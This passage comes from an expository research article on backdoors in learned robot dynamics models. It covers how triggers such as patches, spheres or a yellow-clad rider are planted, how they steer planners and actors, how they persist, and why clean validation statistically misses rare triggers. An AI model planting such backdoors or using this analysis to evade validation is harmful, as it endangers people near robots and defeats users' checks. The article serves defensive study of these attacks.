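# Backdoors in learned dynamics models that are triggered by rare states, and the limits of detecting them

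## Learned dynamics models, controllers and backdoors

A learned dynamics model, which robotics researchers usually call a "world model", is a neural network that predicts how a system will change when something acts on it. For example, it can take the current state of a robot and the objects around it, along with an action the robot could take, and output the state that should follow. Separate software, called a controller, uses these predictions to choose the robot's actions, so anyone who can alter the predictions can alter the robot's behaviour without modifying the controller. A backdoor is one way to do this. A backdoored model predicts normally until some rare condition holds, then outputs predictions an attacker chose.

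### From a camera image to a predicted future

A robot arm might have to push a mug to the middle of a kitchen table, with a camera mounted overhead. Researchers often test a simplified version of this task, Push-T, in which a simulated agent pushes a block towards a target position.

The camera image contains far more detail than the job requires, such as the grain of the wood and the shadow of the arm, so the model first compresses it. An encoder e turns the observation o into a latent state z = e(o), a compact vector representing the current situation. Training, rather than a designer, determines how this vector encodes quantities such as the mug's position. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) could still read physical quantities from the latent states of their small model, which trains on a single graphics card in a few hours.

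The transition function f predicts the next latent state, z′ = f(z, a), from the current latent state z and an action a, such as "move the gripper two centimetres left". Training uses recordings of the arm at work. For each recorded step, the model predicts z′, the encoder processes the image that actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the squared distance between the two results. A small distance doesn't guarantee a useful model, because an encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes prediction perfect but the model useless. Maes and colleagues add an extra term in training to rule this out.

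To predict several steps ahead, the model feeds its own output back in, producing a chain called a rollout: z₀ = e(o₀), z₁ = f(z₀, a₀), z₂ = f(z₁, a₁), and so on. Only z₀ comes from a real image, so errors carry over from each prediction to the next, and long rollouts drift from what would really happen.

### Planners and actors

Controllers use rollouts in two ways. In the first, a planner searches through them at every step. In LeWorldModel, the user supplies a goal image g, here a photograph of the table with the mug in the middle. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, runs each through f, and scores it by ‖ẑ − e(g)‖², where ẑ is the last latent state of the rollout. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, draws new ones near them, and repeats. The arm carries out only the first action, or the first few, of the best sequence. The camera then takes a new image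 and the search begins again, which limits how much error accumulates.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) introduced a system for simulated walking and object handling that also plans. It searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward rather than the closest match to a picture. A learned policy suggests some of the candidate sequences to give the search a starting point.

An actor is a separate neural network that maps a latent state directly to an action. DreamerV3, tested on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), uses an actor. During training, the actor proposes an action and the model predicts the next latent state and the reward. This repeats for 16 steps, and another network, the critic, estimates the reward after that. The actor is then trained to favour actions with a higher predicted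 return. In use, it chooses actions without lookahead. The survey *World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between models used to train a policy in imagination and models that a robot consults when choosing an action.

A false prediction from f distorts a planner's choice of action immediately, whereas it distorts an actor's training, and the resulting behavior is stored in the actor's weights. Both designs use the encoder when choosing actions, because a DreamerV3 actor takes latent states as input rather than images, so a false latent state can cause either controller to choose the wrong action.

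Driving systems fit this scheme more loosely. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) uses VaViM, a video model that takes four frames from a car's front camera and predicts the next four, and VaVAM, an action module that uses VaViM's internal representation of the future to output waypoints for the car. In the paper's formulation, the video model receives past frames but no candidate action, and the action module learns from recorded expert driving rather than from rollouts. The action module still depends on the video model, so if the predicted future is wrong, the waypoints are based on that wrong future.

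### Why developers reuse pretrained models

Training a dynamics model takes a lot of recorded experience. Collecting it on physical robots is slow and can put the hardware at risk, so Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, expect pretrained models to circulate through third-party providers. These models circulate as checkpoints, which are saved sets of model weights that other users can load.

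Some developers already build robot models on top of pretrained video models. V-JEPA 2, a video model from 2025, learned from over a million hours of internet video. Its developers then needed only a small amount of robot data to turn it into a dynamics model that could steer a real arm towards a goal image. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the V-JEPA encoder frozen and trains a new transition function behind it on a large mixture of robot demonstrations. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford, fine-tunes NVIDIA's pretrained video model Cosmos-Predict2 (continues its training on new data) into a single network that outputs robot actions, predicted images and estimates of future reward. In June 2026 NVIDIA released Cosmos 3 as an open model, and developers can build task-specific robot models on top of it, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model*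 (2026).

NVIDIA's undated post *10M Downloads and Counting* reports 10 million downloads of its Cosmos model family from Hugging Face, a site where developers share model weights. This figure is a poor measure of use in robots, because it includes models for interpreting video and generating synthetic data, and a download does not mean that a robot in service uses the model.

The reuse of encoders and video models as starting points is well documented, but the sharing of finished dynamics models, to which others attach their own controllers, is closer to a forecast. In *When the World Lies*, one of the main studies of backdoored dynamics models, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) concede that many dynamics models are still small enough for a research laboratory to train. They chose DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel partly because few public checkpoints come with a complete, reproducible control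 system, although Hansen and colleagues did release more than 300 TD-MPC2 checkpoints. Riaño and colleagues base their case on the forecast because they expect larger models to cost too much for most users to retrain.

### What makes a model backdoored

A backdoored model gives output close to that of an honestly trained model on clean input, but gives the output the attacker chose when the trigger condition is met. For a dynamics model, the trigger condition is a set of observations, latent states or state-action pairs, and the output is a predicted next state.

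The idea of a backdoor in a learned model comes from image classification. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that performed well on ordinary images but read stop signs with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. The backdoor survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, and the trigger cut accuracy on those signs by 25% on average.

A backdoored classifier outputs the corrupted decision directly, whereas a dynamics model only outputs predictions, which a controller that the attacker may never have seen uses to choose the robot's actions. Riaño and colleagues treat this as the central difference from earlier backdoors, because the planted behaviour must still take effect after an optimisation that the attacker does not control. For example, when a red sticker that serves as the trigger is visible on the kitchen table, the compromised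 model might predict that a hard shove to the left will bring a mug to the centre of the table. The planner then finds that the shove scores best and knocks the mug onto the floor. An engineer who inspects the planner will find no fault, because it compared its candidates correctly using the model's false prediction.

Shuai and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind into a video model for driving. The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. When the rider appears, the compromised model predicts that the rider will vanish and the road will be clear. The action module, which learned only from clean driving data, then tends to keep driving towards the rider.

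The published attacks differ in how long the attacker's chosen behaviour should last. In the experiments of Riaño and colleagues, it stops once the trigger leaves the image. Huang and colleagues' definition requires it to continue for a set interval after the trigger has gone.

### Two positions for the attacker

An attacker who supplies the checkpoint sets every weight of the dynamics model before the user receives it. In Riaño and colleagues' setup, the user still chooses the controller, the task, the reward function or goal image, the data and the evaluation. A user who wants an actor replaces the supplied reward predictor with a newly trained one and trains a new actor and critic, while a user who wants a planner runs the search on the model as delivered. Both can measure prediction error on their own recordings, run the full task as often as they like, examine the weights and internal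 activations, and fine-tune the model further. But they have no example of the trigger and cannot see how the supplier trained the model.

Riaño and colleagues needed one attack for actors and a different one for planners, so a malicious supplier has to guess which type of controller the user will attach. Neither attack depends on the user's reward or goal. Huang and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows the exact decision module and can fit the backdoor to it. Their user runs the compromised model with that module unchanged, but controls the camera, the image processing and any tests before deployment. Their results are less applicable to a user who trains a controller from scratch.

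The attacker's other position is further downstream, where the developer fine-tunes a sound checkpoint and the attacker can alter part of the fine-tuning data. In the driving experiments of Shuai and colleagues, the attacker adds a small share of altered clips to the video model's training set but cannot change the labels that teach the action module or the software in the car. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes how someone might get that access through a compromised logging system on a deployed robot, a service that pools data from many robots, or an insider with permission to write to the dataset. Their attacker may replace the recorded next state in a limited fraction of steps but must leave the starting state, action and reward unchanged. The attack is meant to make the robot perform badly in general, without a trigger, so it is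 data poisoning but not a backdoor. It is still relevant because someone planting a backdoor could get in the same way, and a defender could look for both attacks in many of the same places.

A developer in this position has more evidence than someone who downloads a finished model. The developer can screen their own dataset, which contains the altered examples, before training starts. They also still have the original checkpoint and can compare its predictions with those of the fine-tuned version. But developers may not make these checks. Shuai and colleagues assume a developer who mainly measures video quality and driving performance on clean clips and does not search systematically for rare conditions that change the predicted future.

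### Run-time perturbations and ordinary errors

An adversarial perturbation can look like a backdoor from outside. It is a change to the input, often too slight for a person to notice, that an attacker designs to cause a model that has no backdoor to fail. Gu and colleagues describe the weaknesses these perturbations exploit as "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker has to find an existing weakness while the model is in use. With a backdoor, the attacker plants the response beforehand and can choose any trigger, including an ordinary object. The term "backdoor" is not used consistently. *TRAP* (2026) presents an "inference-time backdoor" that changes neither the weights nor the training data, so under the two requirements above it is a run-time perturbation.

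Even without an attacker, a dynamics model can predict badly for states and actions unlike those in its training data. *Cosmos Policy* describes a typical case, in which a model trained only on human demonstrations, which mostly show tasks going well, sees few failures and may predict poorly once the robot strays from the demonstrated path. *Cosmos Policy* addresses this by letting the robot act, recording its successes and failures, and fine-tuning the model on them. This works for ordinary error because the robot encounters the missing states as it explores, but it may never encounter a trigger that only the attacker produces. A backdoor can also be triggered in a familiar scene, such as a routine road where the only unusual detail is a rider in yellow.

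A single failure seldom shows which of these has occurred. A bright red patch might confuse even an unpoisoned model, so an experiment that reports only how often the robot misbehaves when the patch is visible cannot separate a planted response from fragility. Researchers can separate them with a matched clean control, an unpoisoned model of the same design tested with the same trigger. If the clean model also fails, the backdoor explains only the difference between their failure rates. Researchers can train this control themselves, and a developer who fine-tuned a trusted checkpoint has something close to it in the original weights. A user who downloaded a finished model usually has neither option, having downloaded it to avoid the cost of training one.

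## How a rare state or action can trigger changed predictions

For a dynamics model, the trigger condition is a set B of latent state-action pairs. Let f be the transition function of an honestly trained model, f̃ the transition function of the backdoored one, and g the prediction the attacker wants. Then:

- f̃(z, a) ≈ f(z, a) if (z, a) is outside B
- f̃(z, a) ≈ g(z, a) if (z, a) is inside B

Many triggers depend only on the state, so B contains that state paired with every possible action. For example, the encoder maps an image of the red sticker on the kitchen table to such a latent state, and the model then makes the attacker's chosen prediction for a push, a lift or any other action. An attacker who supplies the checkpoint also sets the encoder's weights, and so decides which images map to such states.

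The trigger rate p is the share of validation steps on which the condition holds. For N recorded steps:

p = (number of steps t with (zₜ, aₜ) in B) / N

If the trigger condition holds on 3 of 100,000 recorded steps, the trigger rate p is 0.00003. This rate depends on the recordings as much as on the model. Delivery riders in yellow may pass a test car every day in one city and never in another, so the same backdoored model would have a different trigger rate in each city. The rate also doesn't predict how often the backdoor will act once a robot is in use. If the trigger is a sticker on a table, the attacker can put it there at any time.

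Planners make the count less clear-cut because the definition covers only steps that the robot took. At each of those steps, a planner also runs the model on hundreds of candidate sequences that the robot never carries out. Some of these simulated steps can fall inside B while the robot itself is far from it, and they have no real outcomes to compare with the predictions.

### Four kinds of condition

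An object added to the scene is the easiest condition for an attacker to control. Nobody else has a reason to put that sticker on the table, so p stays close to zero until the attacker puts it there. The condition then holds for as long as the sticker is in the camera's view.

The trigger can also be a rare arrangement of things that belong in the scene, such as the mug upside down in the far left corner with the gripper open above it. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) gives a driving example, although the backdoor there is in a controller that outputs accelerations directly, without a dynamics model. The trigger was a combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. In one simulated run, the automated car was travelling at 3.99 m/s and the car in front at 3.64 m/s, with 13.45 metres between them. The controller would normally have accelerated gently, at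 0.18 m/s², but the backdoored controller braked at 2.1 m/s², and waves of stop-and-go traffic formed behind the car. The driver of the car in front could create this combination deliberately, but ordinary traffic could also produce it occasionally.

A dynamics model takes an action as input, so its trigger can include the action too. The model might predict correctly for every move except one, such as lifting the gripper while it touches the rim of the mug. An ordinary policy, a network that maps observations directly to actions, takes no action as input. The nearest tested case is *BACKDOORL* (2021), in which two agents compete and the opponent triggers the victim's backdoor by playing a particular action. The victim detects that action only through its own observations, so in the notation above the trigger is still a condition on the state. A true state-action trigger would affect a planner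 only if the search tried that action, so an attacker would presumably want the false prediction to make the action look attractive.

The fourth kind of condition must hold for several frames in a row, so a sticker that appears only briefly has no effect. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on backdoored policies, distinguishes these sequential triggers from instant ones. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) formalizes them with a memory state q that starts at q₀ and updates with each new observation, q′ = δ(q, o). Two identical images can therefore have different consequences depending on what came before them. In that paper, the attacker keeps the memory outside the policy and uses it to decide when to interfere with the system. In a dynamics model, the latent state can serve as the memory if the model computes it from earlier frames as well as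 the current one, as DreamerV3 does. Otherwise, B must contain short histories rather than single states.

The three main experiments on dynamics models rely almost entirely on the first kind of trigger. Riaño and colleagues changed the camera image, usually by adding a red patch. Huang and colleagues placed a magenta sphere in the simulated scene. Shuai and colleagues inserted a rider into driving footage, and their results also give some evidence on persistence over several frames. None of the three tested a rare physical state or a state-action pair, and the evidence on rare states comes from policies rather than dynamics models.

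### Rare states that the environment can produce

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, defined the idea of a rare-state trigger. They call a trigger "in-distribution" if its pattern occurs in observations that the environment can produce, and "simple" if it does not. Greying out one corner of an Atari screen is a simple trigger, because the game never produces a greyed-out corner. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an in-distribution trigger could be one exact combination of ball position, speed and direction.

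The main test used a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a green square without stepping on lava. The layout varies but always includes a river of lava and a separate line of three lava squares. When the line and the river form a cross or a T, the backdoored agent is meant to walk into the lava. It did so in 94 of 100 episodes in which it saw the pattern, and it reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern.

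An in-distribution trigger need not be rare. In a second demonstration, several pursuers have to surround an evader, and the trigger occurs when the compromised pursuer is one step away from completing the surround, which happens before every success. Ashcraft and Karra don't report how often random lava layouts form a cross by chance, so the lava experiment gives no value for p.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used the same grid world and added rarity to the definition. Their triggers fit the look of the environment but rely on conditions that almost never arise naturally and that an attacker can create on purpose. Their Breakout trigger is a single missing tile in the wall of bricks, a gap they note is practically impossible under the game's mechanics. By Ashcraft and Karra's definition, it would therefore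 seem to be a simple trigger that looks natural. A tester looking for the trigger could encounter a lava cross by running the environment for long enough, but no amount of normal play would produce the missing tile.

These results show that a network can learn to respond to a rare arrangement of ordinary things. It is an open question whether a dynamics model could do so and still predict well in neighbouring states, and I would not assume that what holds for policies also holds for dynamics models.

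A sticker makes the image unlike anything in the clean data. But a scene with the mug one centimetre from its trigger position probably has a latent state very close to B, so the model could also make the false prediction during normal operation.

### From the camera image to the wrong action

In the kitchen example, the planner attack of Riaño and colleagues begins when the camera takes an image that includes the sticker. The compromised encoder maps the image to a latent state in one small region, wherever the mug is, and the planner starts its search there. The model's false predictions in that region make action sequences that begin with a hard shove to the left appear to end closest to the user's goal image. The planner chooses one of those sequences, and the arm carries out the shove. If the next image still includes the sticker, this happens again.

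The false predictions matter most because they lead the planner to the attacker's action. Sending the image to the chosen region only sets where the search starts, and the planner could still pick any action from there. In Riaño and colleagues' tests, a visible patch still steered the planner on most steps without the change to the encoder, although a fainter trigger mostly failed without it. The false predictions can steer a planner even if the user has no triggered examples, because a planner searches its model at the moment of use and has no training phase that would require them.

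An actor trains on imagined rollouts from the compromised model. Even without the trigger, some of these rollouts pass through the latent region where the model's predictions are false, and those predictions make one action look much better than the rest. The actor learns to choose that action in those latent states. The user's recordings never include the sticker, but when it appears later, the encoder outputs a latent state from that region and the actor chooses the action. The transition function is no longer in use by then, so the sticker affects the action only through the encoder.

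### How far the trigger steered planners and actors

Riaño and colleagues measured steering with the cosine between the controller's action a and the attacker's target action a*:

cos(a, a*) = (a · a*) / (‖a‖ ‖a*‖)

A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The planners worked on four simulated tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), moving between rooms (TwoRoom), Push-T, and manipulating a cube (Cube). The actors controlled simulated walking and running bodies. The table shows success rates for planners and returns (total reward per episode) for actors, first without and then with the red patch. The last column is the matched clean control.

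| Task | Controller | Cosine with patch, backdoored | Performance, backdoored | Performance, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Planner | 0.95 | 78% → 11% | 81% → 52% |
| TwoRoom | Planner | 0.89 | 87% → 29% | 87% → 87% |
| Push-T | Planner | 0.88 | 82% → 1% | 96% → 94% |
| Cube | Planner | 0.69 | 67% → 25% | 68% → 60% |
| Walker walk | Actor | 1.00 | 961 → 42 | 940 → 940 |
| Cheetah run | Actor | 1.00 | 861 → 1 | 887 → 875 |
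| Quadruped walk | Actor | 0.95 | 519 → 209 | 591 → 585 |
| Walker run | Actor | 0.33 | 445 → 40 | 579 → 540 |

The clearest result came from the Walker walk task. The actor trained on the backdoored model produced the target action on every triggered step, and its return collapsed. The same trigger patch had no effect on an actor trained on an unpoisoned model.

The results on Reacher are less clear because the patch also lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate, by 29 percentage points compared with 67 for the backdoored model. Ordinary sensitivity to an odd image could therefore explain a good part of the damage. It can't explain the direction of the movement, because the unpoisoned model's actions had a cosine of about zero with the target, as they did on all eight tasks. Reporting only task failure would have overstated the backdoor's effect, but the cosine shows that there was a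 planted response.

How often the planner completes the task under the trigger also depends on where the target action leads. In TwoRoom, the planner followed the target action closely but still completed more than a quarter of episodes, because moving in that direction sometimes led to the goal.

In the Walker run test, the attacker prepared the model for a walking body, and the user then trained an actor to run. Four of the six joints followed the target and the other two moved almost exactly the opposite way, so the cosine similarity between the action and the target was about (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The actor still failed at its task. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will train for may lose precise control over the action but still be able to stop the robot from working.

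The user's search settings made little difference. On Reacher, the average cosine stayed above 0.93 when Riaño and colleagues varied the number of candidate sequences fourfold, the number kept in each round sixfold, and the number of rounds tenfold.

Replacing the patch with a change in the arm's colour, a blue tint over the whole image or fairly strong noise gave cosines of 0.95 or more on Reacher. Much fainter noise still steered the planner, with a cosine of 0.91, but success without the trigger fell to an average of 45% and varied widely between training runs. The encoder could no longer separate triggered images from clean ones, so the planted behaviour spread into normal operation. This puts a practical limit on how subtle a trigger can be, at least for this attack, and is the best available reason to suspect that a rare physical state close to common ones would be hard to plant as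 a trigger.

The patch affected the unpoisoned Reacher model by accident. TRAP produces such an effect deliberately, using a patch optimised to change how a planner ranks its imagined rollouts. Huang and colleagues class TRAP as a deployment-time attack that needs direct digital access to the camera stream.

### Effects that outlast the trigger

Riaño and colleagues tested how long the steering lasted by showing the patch on Reacher only during steps 100 to 199. Averaged over 30 episodes, the cosine was 0.02 before the patch appeared, 0.88 while it was visible and 0.06 afterwards. Once the patch was gone, the arm completed its task.

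Huang and colleagues obtained a longer effect. Their magenta sphere appeared halfway through an episode and stayed for about 16% of the episode's length. They tested TD-MPC2, which plans, and DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, which use actors. R2-Dreamer is related to DreamerV3 but learns without reconstructing images. They measured the distance between the executed action and the target action, divided by the square root of the number of action dimensions, so zero is an exact match. The table covers the three benchmarks on which they tested all three systems: DeepMind Control, which contains simulated bodies and mechanisms, and MetaWorld and RoboDesk, which contain robot-arm tasks.

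| System | Benchmark | Error while sphere visible | Error after removal | Unpoisoned model after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | DeepMind Control | 0.030 | 0.138 | 0.961 |
| DreamerV3 | MetaWorld | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.889 |
| DreamerV3 | RoboDesk | 0.322 | 0.305 | 1.154 |
| R2-Dreamer | DeepMind Control | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.945 |
| R2-Dreamer | MetaWorld | 0.306 | 0.250 | 0.933 |
| R2-Dreamer | RoboDesk | 0.319 | 0.379 | 1.165 |
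| TD-MPC2 | DeepMind Control | 0.217 | 0.866 | 0.880 |
| TD-MPC2 | MetaWorld | 0.423 | 0.702 | 0.775 |
| TD-MPC2 | RoboDesk | 0.094 | 0.981 | 1.029 |

The actors kept following the target after the sphere disappeared. TD-MPC2 followed the target while the sphere was visible, but afterward its actions were almost as far from the target as those of an unpoisoned model.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer carry a recurrent latent state from step to step, so a brief appearance of the sphere can influence later decisions. TD-MPC2 plans from a short window of recent frames, and the sphere soon drops out of it. A further test, on a task where a simulated finger spins an object, supports this explanation. Showing the sphere for 16% of the episode reduced TD-MPC2's return by 15 to 18%, depending on the timing, while keeping it in view throughout reduced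 the return by 99.8%. The comparison between TD-MPC2 and the actors isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the attack on TD-MPC2 was also designed to persist for a shorter period.

A recurrent model's memory seems to make persistence possible, but the attacker still has to train for it. Both research groups used DreamerV3, and only Huang and colleagues, who had made persistence an explicit aim of their attack, saw a lasting effect. When they removed that aim, the error after the sphere's removal on the finger task rose from 0.008 to 0.80, close to the unpoisoned model's 0.93. Higher error here means a weaker backdoor effect. On a drawer-opening task the error rose from 0.27 to 0.61, so some of the effect survived there.

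How long the effect lasts varies by task. In the finger task and a key-turning task, DreamerV3's average cosine similarity with the target stayed at 0.95 or above for the rest of the episode. In two robot-arm tasks, it declined gradually and averaged just over 0.7. Even a short effect can do lasting damage if the induced action changes the physical world. In one example, R2-Dreamer had already completed a button-pushing task when the sphere appeared, and the induced action undid the success.

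Each condition in this study had only ten episodes, so its task-failure rates are rough. An unpoisoned R2-Dreamer had a quarter fewer successes on one benchmark in the triggered test, which could be due to sensitivity to the sphere or to chance. The action errors are more reliable, because each is an average over many steps and the gaps between backdoored and unpoisoned actors are large.

Earlier work had shown persistent effects in policies. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), a grid-world agent that saw a patch for a single time step then headed for the attacker's destination instead of the user's. Riaño and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Manoj Parmar in which attacks on recurrent dynamics models, including a DreamerV3 checkpoint, persisted along a trajectory. They say Parmar's attacker had access to later training, unlike the malicious checkpoint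 supplier in their own scenario.

If a trigger's effect persists in the latent state, the set B must also include latent states whose current image looks completely normal, because the trigger appeared some steps earlier. An investigator who examines only the frame in which a robot misbehaved could miss the cause.

### A rider missing from the predicted future

Shuai and colleagues measured the false prediction as well as the action that followed. They counted the attack as successful when the rider was absent from all four predicted frames. Among clips where the rider was visible in all four input frames, this happened in 92.5% for the backdoored model and 18.8% for a model fine-tuned only on clean clips. The backdoor accounts for the difference of about 74 percentage points.

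A looser test also included clips in which the rider appeared in only some of the input frames. The backdoored model's rate fell to 78.4% and the clean model's to 11.3%. Shuai and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the backdoor responds more reliably to a rider who stays in view. That seems plausible, but the looser test mixes different lengths of exposure, so it doesn't give a rate for partial exposure alone. It also shows that the backdoor doesn't strictly require the rider to appear in four consecutive frames, so it isn't a pure example of the fourth kind of condition.

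The number of clips behind these percentages is unclear. Shuai and colleagues list 28 triggered validation clips for this model, but no whole number out of 28 rounds to 92.5%, so the test must have used a different set. All but one of the reported rates for persistent exposure would fit a set of 80 clips, where 92.5% is 74 clips. If the true number is near 80, the gap between the backdoored and clean models is far too large to be chance, but differences of a few points could easily be.

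The effect on driving was similar. The action module continued forward when it should have slowed or yielded in 90.3% of the persistently triggered clips, compared with 17.5% with the clean video model. The missing rider and the unsafe waypoints occurred together in 86.2% of clips, compared with 12.5% with the clean model.

These figures also suggest that the waypoints follow the predicted future. With the clean video model, the action module made an unsafe choice in about two-thirds of the clips where the rider had vanished from the prediction, but in only about 6% of those where the rider remained. The link between false predictions and unsafe actions therefore exists without a backdoor, and the attacker makes the false predictions common. This is a correlation, since clips in which the rider vanishes from the clean model's prediction may differ in other ways. Shuai and colleagues scored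 the waypoints on recorded footage, without a car driving on them, so the figures are not collision rates.

The trigger was only partly specific to the chosen rider. A rider in blue produced the false prediction in 34.2% of clips, and a yellow bicycle did so in 39.9%. Both rates are well below 92.5% but about twice the clean model's rate for the real trigger. There is no matched rate for a clean model shown the blue rider or the bicycle, so it is hard to tell how many of these false predictions are due to the backdoor. If many are, B covers more than the attacker intended, and p is higher than an estimate based only on yellow delivery riders.

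Huang and colleagues found a related spatial effect when they moved their sphere two centimetres from its usual position in the drawer task. The attack still worked but was weaker, by an amount that depended on the direction of the move. In these experiments B has a gradual edge, so the sharply bounded set in the definition is a simplification.

An attacker outside the laboratory would also have to produce the trigger through a real camera. Riaño and colleagues did not test printed patches, Huang and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and Shuai and colleagues edited the rider into existing footage. The closest physical evidence again concerns a policy. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested small printed patches on a TurtleBot3, a wheeled robot. The patch changes the camera image, but the attacker does not control the robot's laser scanner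 readings or its estimate of its own movement. Both vary from run to run, so the same patch can appear with many different combinations of sensor readings. The paper's attack worked more reliably than earlier ones under these conditions. An attacker would face the same difficulty with a dynamics model that combines several sensors into one latent state, because all of those combinations would have to lead into B.

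## Why validation on clean data misses a rare trigger

A user who downloads a dynamics model can test it before using it to control a robot. The usual tests measure how well the model predicts recorded data and how well the robot performs a task with it, and each averages its results over many steps. These tests can miss a rare trigger because it may never occur in the validation data, or may occur in so few steps that its effects barely change the average.

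### What the usual checks average over

Riaño and colleagues expect a user to check reconstructed images, short predictions and task performance. The table lists the measurements used in these checks.

| Check | What it measures | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Difference between a camera image and the image the model rebuilds from its latent state | Pixels, then recorded steps |
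| One-step error | Difference between the predicted next image or latent state and the real one | Pixels or latent dimensions, then recorded steps |
| Multi-step drift | How far a rollout departs from the recorded sequence | Starting points in the recordings |
| Posterior-prior KL | How much a new image changes the latent state the model expected | Recorded steps |
| Task return or success rate | How well the robot does its job | Whole episodes |

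The fourth check applies to models such as DreamerV3, which compute the latent state twice at each step. The prior is a probability distribution p over latent states, based on the previous latent state and the action. The posterior q is the distribution after the encoder has processed the new image. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log(q(z) / p(z))

It is zero if the image changes nothing and grows as the image departs from what the model predicted.

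Averaging over pixels or latent dimensions can hide an error even within a single step. A distant delivery rider fills a small part of a camera image, so a predicted image that leaves the rider out can still have a low average error. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, found a similar fault that arose without an attacker. They added up to 30 cells to a small grid world, and these cells changed regardless of what the agent did. The average distance between the model's predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to about 0.002, so the model predicted practically the same future for every action. Its validation loss still kept improving, because the extra cells dominated the prediction. On the Atari game Freeway, choosing the checkpoint with the best validation loss produced a model with this fault in 17 of 36 runs.

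### How the mean dilutes a rare error

Let e₀ be the model's mean error on steps outside the trigger condition and e₁ its mean error on steps inside it. If the condition holds on a share p of the validation steps, the overall mean error is

E = (1 − p)e₀ + p e₁

Dividing by e₀ gives the relative increase:

E / e₀ = 1 + p(e₁/e₀ − 1)

Suppose the trigger condition holds on one step in 100,000, and the error there is 100 times normal. The mean error is then 1 + 0.00001 × 99 = 1.00099 times the normal error, an increase of about 0.1%.

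A user could notice this shift only if it were larger than the normal differences between clean models. Riaño and colleagues measured the one-step error of seven clean models they had trained independently. The median was 0.00201, and the interquartile range (the middle half of the values) ran from 0.00178 to 0.00217. That spread is 19% of the median, almost 200 times the shift in the example. A backdoor with the same trigger rate would produce a shift that large only if the error while the trigger condition held were about 19,000 times normal. If the error stayed at 100 times normal, the condition would have to hold on about one step in 500.

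The false prediction's error may be less than 100 times the usual error. An attacker who wants a car to keep driving when a rider is ahead needs the model to predict a believable empty road, and that prediction is wrong only where the rider should be.

A simple remedy for dilution is to inspect the steps with the largest errors instead of the mean error. A step with 100 times the normal error would probably rank near the top. Models without a backdoor also make large errors, for instance when a gripper hits something unexpectedly, so someone would have to explain each case. This check can reveal the trigger only if the trigger condition occurs in the validation data.

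### How many steps it takes to meet the condition

If validation steps were independent draws, the probability that n of them all missed the condition would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once, this probability must fall to 0.05:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

With p = 0.00001, the user needs about 300,000 independent steps. Shuai and colleagues used 6,019 validation clips in their driving experiments. If a trigger condition held in one clip in 100,000 and the clips were independent, this set would have about a 6% chance of containing at least one example.

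Steps in a robot's recordings are far from independent. A mug that is upside down at one step is almost certainly upside down at the next, so the condition tends to hold for many consecutive steps and then not again for a long time. Suppose that each episode lasts 1,000 steps and that each visit to the condition lasts 50. At p = 0.00001, an episode contains 0.01 triggered steps on average. Since they come in groups of 50, the average number of visits per episode is 0.01/50 = 0.0002, or one visit in 5,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing a visit therefore takes about 3 × 5,000 = 15,000 episodes. In general, with episodes of T steps and visits of L steps, the number of episodes needed is

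3L / (pT)

The 15,000 episodes contain 15 million steps, 50 times the estimate for independent steps. At ten steps a second, a single robot would have to run continuously for more than 17 days to collect them. A simulator could collect them much faster, but only for conditions it can produce.

Even this assumes that the episodes are independent. If all 15,000 take place at the same table under the same lamp, they provide hardly more evidence about a trigger that depends on the lighting than one episode would.

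An attacker can create a rare condition by combining less rare states of an ordinary object. Suppose the mug is upside down on 1% of steps, in the far left corner on 1% and under an open gripper on 1%. If these are independent, all three hold together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 of steps, and the user needs 3 million independent steps, or 150,000 episodes under the assumptions above. A report on the validation data would show thousands of examples of each feature, so coverage could easily look good. Real features are seldom independent, though. The combination is more common than the product suggests if people tend to put upside-down mugs in that corner to dry, and it may not occur at all if the arm never opens its gripper there.

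When p = 0, 3/p has no finite value, and no number of clean episodes will reveal the trigger. This is the usual case for triggers that only the attacker produces, such as the missing Breakout tile, the red patch or the magenta sphere. More clean testing helps only with conditions that the environment produces. For those, testers can need fewer than 3/p episodes if they steer the system towards rare states instead of waiting for them. The limit on sampling is separate from the mathematical results on backdoors that no efficient test can find.

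### What a clean record bounds

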